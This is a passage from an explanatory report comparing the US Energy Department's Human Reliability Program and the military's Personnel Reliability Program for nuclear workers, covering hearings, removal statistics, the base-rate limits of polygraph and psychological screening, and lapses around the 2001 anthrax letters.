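Dietz chooses the hearing. The *Office of Hearings and Appeals* section of the Code of Federal Regulations gives him the right to appear in person, call witnesses, present documents and bring a lawyer at his own expense. He can cross-examine the witnesses against him as far as national security permits. Witnesses testify under oath, and neither side may speak privately with the judge about the case. The department's lawyer must help bring out facts both for and against Dietz.

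These are substantial rights, but Dietz has to meet a severe standard. He must show that the revocation was "clearly erroneous" or that extraordinary circumstances justify certifying him again, and the judge has to resolve any doubt against him. The judge also may not consider evidence that he has recovered since the manager's decision, even if a new medicine makes him perfectly well a month later. He would do better to show that the missed shifts were approved leave and that somebody else skipped the step.

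The judge should issue a decision within 30 days of receiving the transcript or closing the record, whichever comes later. The losing side, whether Dietz or the site manager, can then ask an Under Secretary of the department to review the decision, so a ruling in Dietz's favor could be overturned. The Under Secretary considers only the evidence already in the record and has no deadline. If Dietz wins, he must complete any yearly checks that have come due before resuming his duties.

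There is a reasonable argument for favoring removal. If keeping an unreliable person in the post does 99 times as much harm as removing a reliable one, removal is the better choice whenever the chance that the person is unreliable exceeds 1 percent. By the same reasoning, many of the people removed would have been safe, which is a good reason to treat temporary removal as a precaution and keep paying them. Part 712 describes temporary removal as a precaution but makes no similar statement about revocation.

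Some workers lose certification without a hearing. A worker who refuses to answer relevant questions may lose it for failing to cooperate, and can then only ask the manager to reconsider. If the department revokes a worker's Q clearance, HRP certification ends automatically because the clearance is an entry requirement. The department calls this administrative termination, and it also applies when a worker retires or moves to a job outside the program. A worker who loses a clearance can contest that loss under Part 710, the separate regulation for clearances, but can't have a second hearing about the HRP.

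### A case about a clearance

The Office of Hearings and Appeals also rules on clearances, under Part 710. In *Personnel Security Hearing* (2022), Administrative Judge Cronin considered whether a person, whose name the department redacted, was eligible to hold one. The case was filed on December 29, 2021, and Cronin issued the decision on May 6, 2022.

The case was about a clearance, so it shows little about how a judge would apply the test that Dietz faced. Winning a clearance case also doesn't guarantee a place in the HRP.

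### The 2018 revision

Much of this procedure took its present form in 2018, in the first comprehensive update of Part 712 since 2004. The Department of Energy had proposed the changes in June 2017. Three individuals and one contractor, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, commented on the proposal, far fewer than had commented on the merger of the two older programs. The department made several clarifications in response to the contractor's comments.

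The revision made explicit what a worker must prove at a hearing, and established that HRP officials can take up a security concern even after the clearance authorities have resolved it in the worker's favour. The worker may then have to answer the same allegation again, with doubt counting against him. This follows from the idea that the HRP is the more demanding standard, but it must be hard on someone who thought the matter was over.

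Savannah River Nuclear Solutions complained that the standard for temporary removal was too subjective. The Department of Energy responded by requiring officials to tie every removal to one or more of the listed warning signs. This still leaves supervisors wide discretion, because the last item on the list covers "any unusual conduct" and any circumstances that tend to show unreliability, and a supervisor could fit almost any worry into it. But the supervisor must at least name a behaviour, which gives the worker something definite to dispute.

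The department also changed its definition of a safety concern. A condition or violation previously had to cause a "substantial" probability of harm, but now a "reasonable" probability is enough. The department described the change as a call for common sense and agreed that breaking a safety rule should lead to removal only if it raises doubt about the person's ability to do the job. Still, the new wording seems to make removal easier. The department's guide for workers keeps the old definition, so a worker who relies on it could misjudge the threshold.

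One change lets an Under Secretary exempt someone from an entry requirement, including the Q clearance, on a case-by-case basis if this would not endanger life, property or national security. In June 2023, the department amended the 2018 text's provision on the Under Secretary's final decision, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

### The proposal to let Part 712 expire

The rule that the Department of Energy (2026) issued in May and withdrew in July would have made all of Part 712 expire on July 13, 2031, unless the Secretary of Energy extended it. The Secretary could have extended it any number of times, by up to five years each time. Amending the regulation would not have postponed the expiry date.

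The department argued that agencies rarely review old regulations unless forced to, and that a deadline would force them. Part 712 gives this argument some support, since its first comprehensive update came 14 years after the original regulation. The department also promised to seek public comment on costs and benefits before letting any regulation lapse.

Fourteen state attorneys general, in *Comments on Direct Final Rule Entitled “Zero-Based Regulating”* (2026), replied that a regulation could still expire if the department did nothing. They singled out Part 712 and six others that would expire after five years instead of one. The department had justified the longer period by saying these regulations were important, which the attorneys general said contradicted its claim that the change was too routine to need normal public consultation. They also objected that the department had not explained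 how it would control access to nuclear devices if the regulations expired.

The objection about access seems more serious. An expiry date can prompt a useful review of a rule on grant applications, where a gap of a few months might do little harm. A gap in certifying people who handle plutonium would be much more dangerous, and the department could have required periodic reviews without making the regulation lapse if it missed one.

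The Department of Energy's identical proposal remained open after the withdrawal. Foley & Lardner reported in July that the department had announced no timetable for a final decision. In August 2026, Part 712 still had no expiry clause.

An expiry would also affect the two-person rule, which relies on HRP certification. The department could presumably recreate the program through internal orders and its contracts with the companies that run the plants. Workers would then keep the right to a hearing only if the department included it in those orders or contracts.

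## How does the military's Personnel Reliability Program differ?

In the Department of Energy's program, several people in different roles review a worker before a senior federal manager decides on certification. In the armed forces, one person, usually the unit's commander, makes most of that judgement. The Department of Defense calls the Personnel Reliability Program "the commander's program" and holds the commander solely accountable for deciding who is fit for nuclear duty.

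The programs differ partly because commanders have authority over service members on and off duty, and military doctors usually treat them. The armed forces therefore already hold much of the information that the Department of Energy has to collect through releases and yearly examinations. Military medical staff can disclose a service member's health information to the program without that person's permission, but civilians and contractors have to authorise the disclosure.

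### Critical and controlled positions

The Department of Defense divides PRP posts into two classes according to what the holder could do. People in critical positions have both access to a weapon and technical knowledge of it, or can cause a launch, or control the codes and devices used to release weapons. Missile crew members and technicians who modify warheads are in critical positions. People in controlled positions have access without technical knowledge, or they guard weapons or control entry to them. The operator of a crane that lifts a weapon is in a controlled position. Cooks and clerks in the same unit need no certification if they have no access.

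Technical knowledge here means only knowledge that would let someone tamper with a weapon in ways that could go undetected during normal work and cause, for instance, an unauthorised detonation or a weapon that fails. The crane operator could drop a weapon, but everyone nearby would notice. A skilled technician could do something that a less skilled partner would miss, so the two-person rule is weaker against the technician and the technician's reliability matters more.

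A critical position requires eligibility for Top Secret information, while a controlled one requires only Secret, which is lower than the Q clearance that the HRP requires of everyone. Under the PRP, even a person who could divert a Category I quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium while acting alone is in a controlled position, so Secret eligibility is enough. But the PRP also covers people who could divert Category II quantities, which are smaller, whereas the Department of Energy's listed posts cover only Category I.

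Commanders must keep the number of PRP posts to the minimum the mission requires and review the list every year. Personnel from some NATO allies also have access to American nuclear weapons, and a senior Pentagon official must ensure that those countries run equivalent programs.

### The commander's two jobs

Under the PRP, a certifying official certifies people for nuclear work. This official must be responsible for nuclear operations and have enough personal contact with subordinates to keep evaluating them. The person who decides whether subordinates are reliable therefore also needs their work done. For example, a squadron commander who is short of technicians might suspect that her best one is drinking too much. If she suspends him, the work falls behind, and her superiors may hold the delay against her.

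There are good reasons to give her the decision anyway. She sees the technician far more often than a visiting psychologist would, knows what his job demands, and can act the same day. She will also probably be blamed if he causes an accident.

A higher-level reviewing official screens and certifies the commander and must approve every decertification. But the Department of Defense doesn't require this official to examine each decision to keep someone in the program. This review therefore protects people from unfair removal more than it protects the weapons from an overly lenient commander.

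The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), a manual that adds the service's own rules to the Pentagon's, bars anyone from being both the certifying and the reviewing official for the same unit. Oddly, an official in either role who is suspended from nuclear duties may still perform the program's administrative functions, and it isn't clear whether these include judging other people's reliability.

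The commander decides how medical facts affect a person's duties, with advice from a designated medical professional called the competent medical authority. This professional, who can be a physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant, decides which facts could affect the person's suitability and passes them on to the commander.

### Screening and continuous evaluation

Before certifying someone, the commander verifies the person's security clearance, reads the personnel file and considers the results of a health records review. The candidate must also take a drug test and show the potential to become technically proficient. Finally, the commander interviews the candidate, and may not combine the interview with a routine briefing for new arrivals. Candidates must also have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". Even a sober and careful candidate could fail that requirement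 if they had doubts about carrying out a launch order.

The health review mostly consists of checking the candidate's records. If the records are inadequate, the medical authority must evaluate the candidate, and it consults a mental health professional when there is reason to. A candidate with a complete and unremarkable file may therefore join the PRP without meeting a psychologist, while everyone in the Department of Energy's program must have an interview with one every year.

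PRP certification also lasts as long as the person performs the duties, rather than expiring each year, although the security investigation must be renewed every five years. The program relies instead on commanders, colleagues and the certified people themselves to report problems as they arise. Colón-Francia and Fortner quote an Air Force colonel who said that an ordinary airman might not have to tell the unit commander about a pending divorce, but an airman in the PRP does. Certified people must also agree to let officials look at their police, employment, credit and mental health records.

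This system has a gap when someone is away. The Department of the Air Force therefore requires a records check and a new interview after more than 60 days of deployment, travel or leave during which nobody could evaluate the person. Reservists lose their nuclear duties if they go more than 75 days without performing them or training for them, and get them back after similar checks.

The commander doesn't have to know the reason for every suspension. A victim of sexual assault can make a confidential report and tell the medical authority about any effect on their work. If necessary, the medical authority can recommend a suspension without revealing the assault.

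### Suspension, decertification and return

If Carl Dietz, the invented plutonium technician, were an Air Force missile maintainer with the same missed shifts, outburst and skipped safety step, his commander could immediately suspend him from nuclear duties. Others could recommend the suspension, but only the commander, as the certifying official, could order it. It could initially last three months, and the commander could extend it three months at a time, up to a total of one year. If the problem persisted, the Air Force would require the commander to finish decertifying him before the year was up. The Department of Energy sets no such limit on a temporary removal.

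If the commander concluded that Dietz no longer met the standards, she would have 15 working days to give him her reasons in writing. The reviewing official would then examine the case and could ask Dietz or the medical authority for more information. If the official agreed with the commander, the decertification would become part of Dietz's permanent record.

Under the Department of Defense manual, Dietz would have no right to a hearing before an administrative judge. The department tells each service to establish due process procedures but leaves the details to the service. In the Air Force, he could send headquarters a written request for reconsideration, with supporting evidence. The request would go up his chain of command, and the commander who removed him and the reviewing official who approved the removal would both have to add their recommendations.

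But the PRP makes more allowance for recovery. Dietz could ask for reinstatement by arguing that the reason for his removal no longer existed, an argument he could not make in a Department of Energy hearing. Someone decertified for alcohol use disorder, for example, can apply after completing intensive treatment and a year of strict aftercare, if a psychological evaluation is favourable. The head of the service or agency, or an office acting for the head, must approve the request, and the applicant then repeats the initial screening.

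Commanders must remove people for reasons such as drug trafficking, a severe substance use disorder, failure to complete treatment for an alcohol disorder, or loss of a security clearance. They must also reject anyone who has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks, whereas the Department of Energy asks for five years without hallucinogens. Cannabis use before joining the military does not necessarily disqualify someone.

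The same list includes the commander's loss of confidence in a person's reliability. Commanders can therefore remove someone who meets every more specific requirement, though they must explain the decision to the reviewing official. For most other problems, such as debt, crime or misuse of computer systems, the department lists aggravating and mitigating circumstances and asks for an "overall common sense judgment".

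### From automatic suspension to commanders' judgement

Commanders used to have less discretion. Under earlier rules, they had to temporarily decertify someone as soon as they received information that was, or appeared to be, a reason for decertification. The program also once had more potentially disqualifying conditions, including degraded job performance as a result of hypnosis, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

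In 2012 the Air Force had more than 12,000 people in the PRP, and Colón-Francia and Fortner estimated that bases spent nearly 38,000 hours running it that year. This is only about three hours per person, but it probably leaves out the working time units lost while people waited to return to duty. Airmen highlighted the administrative burden in an internal assessment in 2012, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, did so in 2013. Major General Garrett Harencak, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Force's headquarters staff, agreed that the program was "overly bureaucratic", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Healthy Crew*.

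The Air Force announced its reform in February 2014. It rewrote its manual to set one standard for the whole service, dropped the extra guidance that lower headquarters had issued, and told medical staff to focus on whether people were physically and mentally fit.

The change airmen noticed most was that a medical appointment no longer made them unavailable by default. Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC continues progress on Force Improvement Program initiatives* (2014) gives the example of a visit to an off-base dentist, which could previously take an airman off nuclear duty automatically. Under the new approach, commanders would presume that the airman was fit. At F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, airmen with outside appointments had needed a form called the orange sheet, and couldn't return to duty until the medical authority had reviewed it and talked to them. The base abolished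 the form, but airmen still had to report their appointments (Mayfield, *PRP changes*, 2014).

The old rule had some basis, because a dentist may prescribe a strong painkiller, but it treated a routine cleaning and a sedating drug alike. The more precise 2024 manual requires that the commander be notified immediately when an airman receives a psychoactive, narcotic or sedating drug that the medical authority thinks could impair critical decisions.

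The Department of Defense made similar changes for all the services. Two reviews of the nuclear forces in 2014 led to 17 recommendations on reliability programs. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, reduced the requirements to nine essential elements, including citizenship, a clearance, a medical evaluation, an interview with the commander and continuous monitoring. The department's 2015 manual dropped the immediate temporary decertification and barred the services from adding their own PRP requirements. GAO said the purpose was to reduce administrative burdens.

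In February 2016 the Air Force took its security forces, the airmen who guard bases and weapons, out of the PRP. They had needed to qualify for both the PRP and Arming and Use of Force, the program that determines which of them may carry weapons. The 2014 reviews described this as redundant, and Air Force officials said it left the service short of qualified guards. The Air Force wrote the nine elements into the arming program and applied it to all its security forces, including those at bases without nuclear weapons. It also reviewed 3,167 guards who had been removed from the PRP or rejected for it, and found 2,628 of them eligible. Some had recovered from medical problems, and others had failed to meet conditions that no longer applied, so the figure doesn't show that most of the original decisions were wrong.

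The change made the consequences more serious for guards who still failed. Losing PRP certification does not necessarily count against someone in other work, but a guard who can't qualify under the arming program must retrain for a different job or leave the service.

The Air Force's 2024 manual continues the move towards simpler decisions. Its stated aim is to let certifying officials judge reliability more efficiently, and it warns them not to use the PRP to remove people merely for "risk avoidance". But every certified service member must take a drug test each calendar year, and a positive result leads to removal if an investigation substantiates it. The Air Force also does not allow interim certification for controlled positions, though the Pentagon's manual allows it while a background investigation is unfinished.

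### Chemical and biological work

The Department of Defense also applies the PRP model of screening and continuous evaluation to people who work with the most dangerous chemical and biological agents. The assistant secretary who sets PRP policy is also responsible for chemical and biological defence programs.

Biological work probably depends even more on the reliability of the individual than nuclear work does. Warheads are large and a unit can count them, but a scientist could take a trace of a bacterial culture and grow more elsewhere, and the laboratory might find nothing missing.

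### Which program better separates the judge from the mission?

The table compares the two nuclear programs.

| | Department of Energy (HRP) | Department of Defense (PRP) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts covered | Work with nuclear explosives or Category I material, related sensitive information, and other approved posts | Critical and controlled positions, including crews, maintainers, code handlers and some guards |
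| Who decides | The senior federal manager at the site, or a designee, after four reviews | The certifying official, usually the unit commander |
| Medical and psychological checks | Yearly medical assessment and psychological interview; standardised test every third year | Review of health records at entry; further evaluation when needed |
| Testing | At least one random drug test and one random alcohol test every 12 months | Mandatory drug testing, yearly for Air Force service members; no routine alcohol test in the manual |
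| Appeal | Reconsideration by the site manager, or a hearing before an administrative judge | Automatic review by a higher official; written request for reconsideration in the Air Force |

The Department of Energy separates the two roles better. A psychologist and a security specialist who don't manage the worker must review the case every year, and certification lapses without these reviews. A worker who loses certification can also appeal to a judge who has no part in running the plant.

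The separation is incomplete, though. The senior manager who certifies people presumably also wants the site to meet its production schedule, and the HRP management official may work for the contractor. Only the worker can ask for a hearing, so the judge never reviews a decision to keep someone who should have been removed.

Before 2014, the complaints about the PRP were mostly that it was too strict, although the commander's double role would seem likely to make it too lenient. Commanders took people off duty for trivial reasons, in part because the rules required it and perhaps also because they feared criticism from inspectors. The reforms removed much of that pressure, so a commander whose unit is short of people now has less to stop her from keeping a technician on duty when his reliability is in doubt. When GAO reported, the Air Force had not yet reviewed how well the 2016 change for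 guards was working.

The same conflict of interest can affect a whole service. The Air Force needed more guards, rewrote the standard for who could be one, and ran its own assessment of the new standard at six bases before adopting it. It concluded that the standard was adequate and even held guards to a higher level for armed duty. It may have been right, but a reviewing official inside the Air Force is poorly placed to challenge a decision the whole service has made.

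The Air Force has partly separated the roles at entry. The Administrative Qualification Cell, an office at its personnel centre, screens most active-duty members before they move to nuclear posts. The office has no missile squadron to staff, and it can reject junior personnel without consulting the commander who is waiting for them. Once they arrive, the commander decides whether they stay. Commanders could keep that decision while the Air Force extended the check by having reviewing officials examine a random sample of the people whom commanders kept after a warning sign.

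## How many people do the programs remove, and can screening find the dangerous ones?

Between 1975 and 1990, the armed forces permanently removed 66,133 people from nuclear duties under the PRP, about 4 percent of certified personnel each year. This total is the sum of the yearly counts that Abrams compiled from the Pentagon's annual reports on the program (he printed a total of 66,503, which doesn't match those counts). The table shows selected years, with the percentage of removals that Abrams attributed to drug and alcohol abuse.

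| Year | People in the PRP | Permanently removed | Removal rate | Removals for drug abuse | Removals for alcohol abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% | 38% | 3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% | 34% | 7% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% | 33% | 13% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% | 40% | 12% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% | 27% | 15% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% | 22% | 16% |
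| 1988 | 82,736 | 2,294 | 2.8% | 11% | 17% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% | 8% | 18% |

The program shrank by almost half over these years. A Pentagon official told Abrams that the military had fewer weapons, kept them at fewer sites and needed fewer guards because of automated surveillance. The removal rate also fell, mostly in drug cases. Commanders removed people for all other reasons combined at almost the same rate, about 2.9 percent in 1983 and 2.6 percent in 1990.

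Over the whole period, the reasons were as follows.

| Reason for removal, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits that make someone unreliable | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

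GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) gives similar figures. About 66,500 people were in the PRP in 1990, 1,800 of them civilians, and the program permanently removed less than 4 percent of its members a year. GAO probably relied on the same military records, so its report only weakly confirms the earlier figures.

Abrams's yearly series stops at 1990, and the later Air Force figures in the previous section can't extend it. The 2012 figure counts members but not removals, and the guards whose cases the service reviewed after the 2016 reform included some who had never been admitted to the program.

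There is less public information about removals from the HRP. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Procurement Administration and Human Reliability Program Revocations Within the Office of Secure Transportation* (2016) examined revocations among the federal agents who transport nuclear weapons, who make up a small part of the program. In August 2024 the same office finished a broader audit, *Implementation and Administration of the Human Reliability Program at the Savannah River Site*, but withheld it from the public because it contains sensitive nuclear information.

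### Reading a removal rate

A removal rate depends on three things that nobody has published. If *u* is the share of people who are unreliable, *d* the chance that the program removes an unreliable person, and *f* the chance that it removes a reliable one, then

removal rate = *ud* + (1 − *u*)*f*.

An excellent program, a dangerous one and an unfair one could all report removing about 3 percent of their members. In the excellent program, 3 percent of the members might be unreliable, and the program catches all of them. In the dangerous one, 20 percent might be unreliable, and the program catches only 15 percent of those. In the unfair one, only 1 percent might be unreliable, and commanders remove half of them along with 2.5 percent of the reliable members.

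The Air Force's figures show why removal rates are hard to interpret. From 1977 to 1983, according to Abrams, it removed an average of 3,124 people a year from a PRP force of 53,821, or 5.8 percent. Subtracting these figures from the totals for all the services leaves a rate of about 3.8 percent for the others. It is more likely that the Air Force was stricter or looked harder than that it had worse people. In the 1980 survey of drug use, 14 percent of Air Force respondents had used drugs in the previous 30 days, compared with 29 percent in the army, 33 percent in the navy and 37 percent in the marines, although the survey covered whole services rather than nuclear personnel specifically.

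The number of people removed also depends on what the rules forbid. At one base, GAO found that 6 of the 54 people whose files it examined had used drugs before joining the military. One had told medical staff that he smoked marijuana 20 to 30 times in high school. His commander certified him anyway, and nothing in the file explained why. At the time, the Pentagon was drafting a directive that would excuse experimental marijuana use only up to six times, so the same man could have become unacceptable under the new rule.

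Abrams found the figures disturbing and concluded from the 1,900 removals in 1990 that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. This doesn't follow, because 1,900 is the number removed over a year. At that rate, about 475 unreliable people would have been serving on a typical day if each had been unreliable for three months before removal, and about 5,700 if each had been unreliable for three years. Some of those removed for a poor attitude may also have been no danger to anyone.

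Abrams also suspected that the program caught only the most obviously unstable people, or the unluckiest, and he could find no independent evaluation of it. This worry is harder to answer because nobody counts the unreliable people who stay in the program. A few become known later, such as John Walker, a navy communications specialist in the PRP who led a spy ring that sold secrets to the Soviet Union.

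### Impairment is common and testable

None of the six official reasons for removal is specifically about sabotage, theft or spying. Somebody who planned one of these might have been removed for a bad attitude or a criminal conviction, but the tables wouldn't show this. They mostly record people who drank, took drugs, were unwell, broke rules or did their jobs badly.

These are real dangers, and a program can find them because they leave evidence. A drug stays in the body for days, and a heavy drinker will probably come to work smelling of alcohol eventually. Test results from nuclear plants show how much observation helps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 1999* (FFD stands for fitness for duty) reports that 140 of 54,457 random drug and alcohol tests that year were positive, or 0.26 percent. When managers ordered a test for a specific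 reason, such as suspicious behaviour, 120 of 736 were positive, or 16.3 percent.

A test based on suspicion was therefore about 60 times as likely to be positive. But random tests still found slightly more people in total, presumably people whose supervisors had noticed nothing. The random rate was a little higher the following year, at 204 positives in 51,955 tests, according to the NRC's *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 2000*.

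Someone who intends to steal plutonium is much harder to detect. He may be sober, punctual and good at his job, he knows that people are watching for warning signs, and no laboratory test can detect his intention. Such people are also so rare that even a good test would flag mostly innocent people.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known illustration of this problem involves the polygraph, which some HRP posts may require. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner uses those responses to judge whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's research review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), describes a hypothetical government agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The Council assumed an accuracy of 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though it thought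 a polygraph could not really be that accurate.

An examiner can set the threshold for failing the test low, to catch most spies, or high, to avoid accusing loyal people.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Total who fail | 1,606 | 41 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

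With the low threshold, 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of loyal employees fail the test, so a spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee. Failing raises the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200. For half of those who fail to be spies, the test would have to catch the same 8 spies but fail only 8 loyal employees instead of 1,598.

A test this accurate would be far more useful against a common problem. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 employees had a drinking problem and the test detected it as well as the imagined polygraph detects spying. It would flag 400 of them and 1,520 others, so about one flagged person in five would have the problem. A doctor who examined all 1,920 could expect to find hundreds of real cases, while an investigator looking into 1,606 suspected spies would have to clear 1,598 of them to find eight people who are actively hiding.

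Removing everyone who failed the polygraph would make little sense. At the 99-to-1 ratio of harms used earlier for Part 712, removing an employee is justified only if the chance that they are unreliable exceeds 1 percent. With the low threshold, that chance is only 0.5 percent for someone who fails. The agency would also lose a sixth of its loyal staff, and the laboratory could hardly do its work without them. This would be a problem even if a spy at a weapons laboratory might do thousands of times as much harm as a wrongful removal, which would justify removing any one employee considered alone.

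Real polygraph results are probably worse than those in the example. The Council based its estimates of accuracy on 57 studies, nearly all of them about a specific incident such as a mock theft. Only four simulated screening, where the examiner has to ask general questions such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information. The Council found only one field study that bore directly on the accuracy of screening job applicants, and that study was flawed. It also warned that people can consciously alter every response a polygraph measures, and a trained foreign agent has the most reason to learn how.

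The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It said that if agencies used the test anyway, a failed result should lead to further investigation and never to dismissal by itself. The Department of Energy later kept the polygraph but limited it mainly to people it had a specific reason to test. The department estimated that this cut the number of employees covered from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

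### Does repeated checking solve the problem?

Defenders of reliability programs can fairly object that the programs don't rely on a single test. Each of the HRP's checks adds information, and several mediocre checks can be good in combination.

Suppose the agency in the Council's example gives all 10,000 employees three different tests, each of which 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of loyal employees fail, and investigates only people who fail all three. If the tests err independently, about 5 of the 10 spies will fail all three (0.8³ = 0.51), along with about 41 loyal employees (0.16³ = 0.004). The high-threshold test flags nearly the same number of loyal employees but catches only two spies. The security office would have about 46 people to investigate, which is a reasonable workload, and about one in nine of them would be a spy.

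Combining screening tests helps only to the extent that their errors are independent, as with two people checking each other's work. A nervous employee who fails one polygraph will probably fail the next, so repeating the same test adds little. Different kinds of evidence are better, because a drug test and a review of bank records are unlikely to wrongly flag the same loyal person for the same reason. But a spy who can deceive his supervisor can probably deceive the psychologist too, and he will prepare for both. The Council thought there were good theoretical reasons to combine methods, but it found no serious research on how well combinations work.

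Continuous evaluation can also catch people who change after they are hired, if those around them notice. The NRC's figures suggest that managers notice drug and alcohol problems, since their suspicions were often right. The figures don't show that managers can recognise a colleague planning a theft.

### What research says about prediction

Doubts about screening are older than the PRP. In 1957 and 1958 the Air Force asked a group of psychologists, psychiatrists and accident specialists about human failure and nuclear safeguards. According to Abrams, the group concluded that effective screening might make an unauthorised launch less likely but couldn't make every act involving nuclear weapons safe.

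Psychological tests can help predict common problems. Abrams cites the Recruit Temperament Survey, a questionnaire that predicted which navy recruits were likely to enter hospital for psychiatric reasons. He also cites a 1960 study in which the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long standardised questionnaire, helped identify rule breakers and people with character disorders in the army. He recommended that the PRP adopt tests of this kind, and the HRP now requires them.

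Researchers could evaluate such tests because the outcomes were common. In a study that followed 11,000 navy recruits, the navy discharged about one in twelve for psychiatric illness during their first enlistment. With hundreds of cases, researchers could compare the test scores of recruits who became ill with those of recruits who didn't.

A similar study of saboteurs is almost impossible. If one certified person in 10,000 eventually committed a serious act of sabotage or theft, researchers would have to follow 100,000 people, more than the entire PRP had in 1990, to expect ten cases. Ten cases would still be too few to test more than a handful of warning signs, and the researchers would miss anyone who was never caught.

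Researchers therefore tend to study warning signs that seem plausible. Greitzer, Kangas and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying at-Risk Employees*, built a model for the Department of Energy that rates employees on behaviour their employers can observe. It looks for signs of psychological and personality traits that the researchers hypothesised would raise the risk of insider abuse. A model like this can make managers' judgements more consistent, but testing whether a high score means a higher risk requires actual insider cases.

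The Department of Defense has considered psychologically screening everyone who applies to it. For *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks*, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed published research and interviewed specialists to examine whether this could prevent future attacks. Both sources suggested that personality traits, emotional problems, poor social skills and mental health symptoms are relevant to the risk, according to a summary by the Pentagon's Office of People Analytics. But a relevant trait can still be a poor predictor. If a trait made people five times as likely to attack, it would be about as informative as the failed polygraph in the Council's example, and nearly everyone who had it would still be harmless.

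Dangerous insiders also don't fit a single type. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research, describes insider threats as an extremely diverse set of problems. A questionnaire that detects hostility might identify an employee likely to attack his colleagues but miss a friendly one who sells documents to pay his debts.

Colleagues see each other when supervisors are absent, but the Pentagon official responsible for the PRP told GAO that reports from peers were "rarely a factor" in alerting supervisors. The directive in force at the time didn't require people to report each other, and friendship and group loyalty gave them reasons not to. The Pentagon was drafting a replacement that introduced a duty to report, with a warning that anyone who kept quiet might come under doubt themselves. That gives people a reason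 to report, but it could also produce more trivial or malicious reports. GAO visited only four sites and did not measure how often colleagues' reports were right.

### Deterrence

A program can also prevent harm without catching anyone. A drug user may stop because he expects a test, and a person with something to hide may never apply for the job. Neither appears in the removal counts, so a low count could be a sign of success.

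The PRP's drug cases are a rare instance where the effect may be visible. The military adopted a "zero tolerance" policy and widespread urine testing in 1981. Applying Abrams's percentages to his yearly totals gives about 1,700 removals for drug abuse that year, 2,000 in 1983, 1,000 in 1984 and 150 in 1990. One would expect this pattern if testing first caught existing users and then discouraged new ones. Fewer users may also have entered the program, since the services were rejecting more of them and the PRP was shrinking. Surveys found that drug use across the military also fell, from 27 percent of personnel in 1980 to about 14 percent in 1985, so laxer enforcement was probably not the only reason removals declined.

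Nobody can run a comparable survey of would-be spies. The National Research Council nevertheless thought that polygraph screening probably had some value in deterring violations, discouraging risky applicants and prompting people to confess. This value comes from people's belief that the test works, whether or not it does. But officials who share that belief may put less effort into background reinvestigations and into watching for security violations at work, which are among the few ways to catch a spy who has passed the test.

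## What went wrong where these controls were in force?

The remedy for a failed safeguard depends on why it failed. A bad rule needs rewriting. Managers have to enforce a sound rule that people ignored, and extend one that never covered the person or act that did the harm. The anthrax letters of 2001, the case that did most to change American practice, involved all three kinds of failure.

### The anthrax letters

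In September and October 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. At least 22 people contracted anthrax, and five died. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins did it alone. Ivins was a senior microbiologist at the U.S. Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), where he had worked with anthrax since 1980. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence. Investigators had traced the spores genetically to a flask in his care, but a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the FBI had overstated the strength of that link. Whether or not he was guilty, there were lapses at the laboratory.

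USAMRIID required researchers to have a key card and either up-to-date vaccinations or protective equipment to enter the rooms where it kept anthrax, but Ivins could work there alone at any hour. He spent less than nine hours there during evenings and weekends from January to July 2001, and more than 31 in September. On each of the three nights before the first letters could have been mailed, he was alone in the laboratory for over two hours, which several microbiologists considered long enough to dry a batch of spores. He could not give investigators a scientific reason for these visits and said he had wanted to escape a difficult home life.

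The hours are circumstantial evidence, but they show how a second person might have made a difference. Treaties forbid drying anthrax, and the Department of Justice thought that colleagues would have been alarmed to see anyone doing it. The access system recorded all his visits, but apparently nobody at the institute looked at the pattern until investigators reconstructed it.

Inventory control was also weak. Ivins kept the log for his own flask, and investigators later found 14 withdrawals that he had not recorded. About 220 millilitres of a stock that had started at roughly a litre were unaccounted for before the mailings. A theft could have gone unnoticed with such poor records, though they do not prove that one occurred.

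A commercial laboratory in the Midwest received some of the same spores in the spring of 2001. Its researchers worked side by side during the day, and nobody was ever alone in the laboratory. On the only four nights when anyone worked late, two employees were always present, a different pair each night. These working arrangements helped investigators clear the 42 people who had been in the room, as did travel and work records showing that most of them could not have driven to the New Jersey mailbox and back.

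### What the screeners missed

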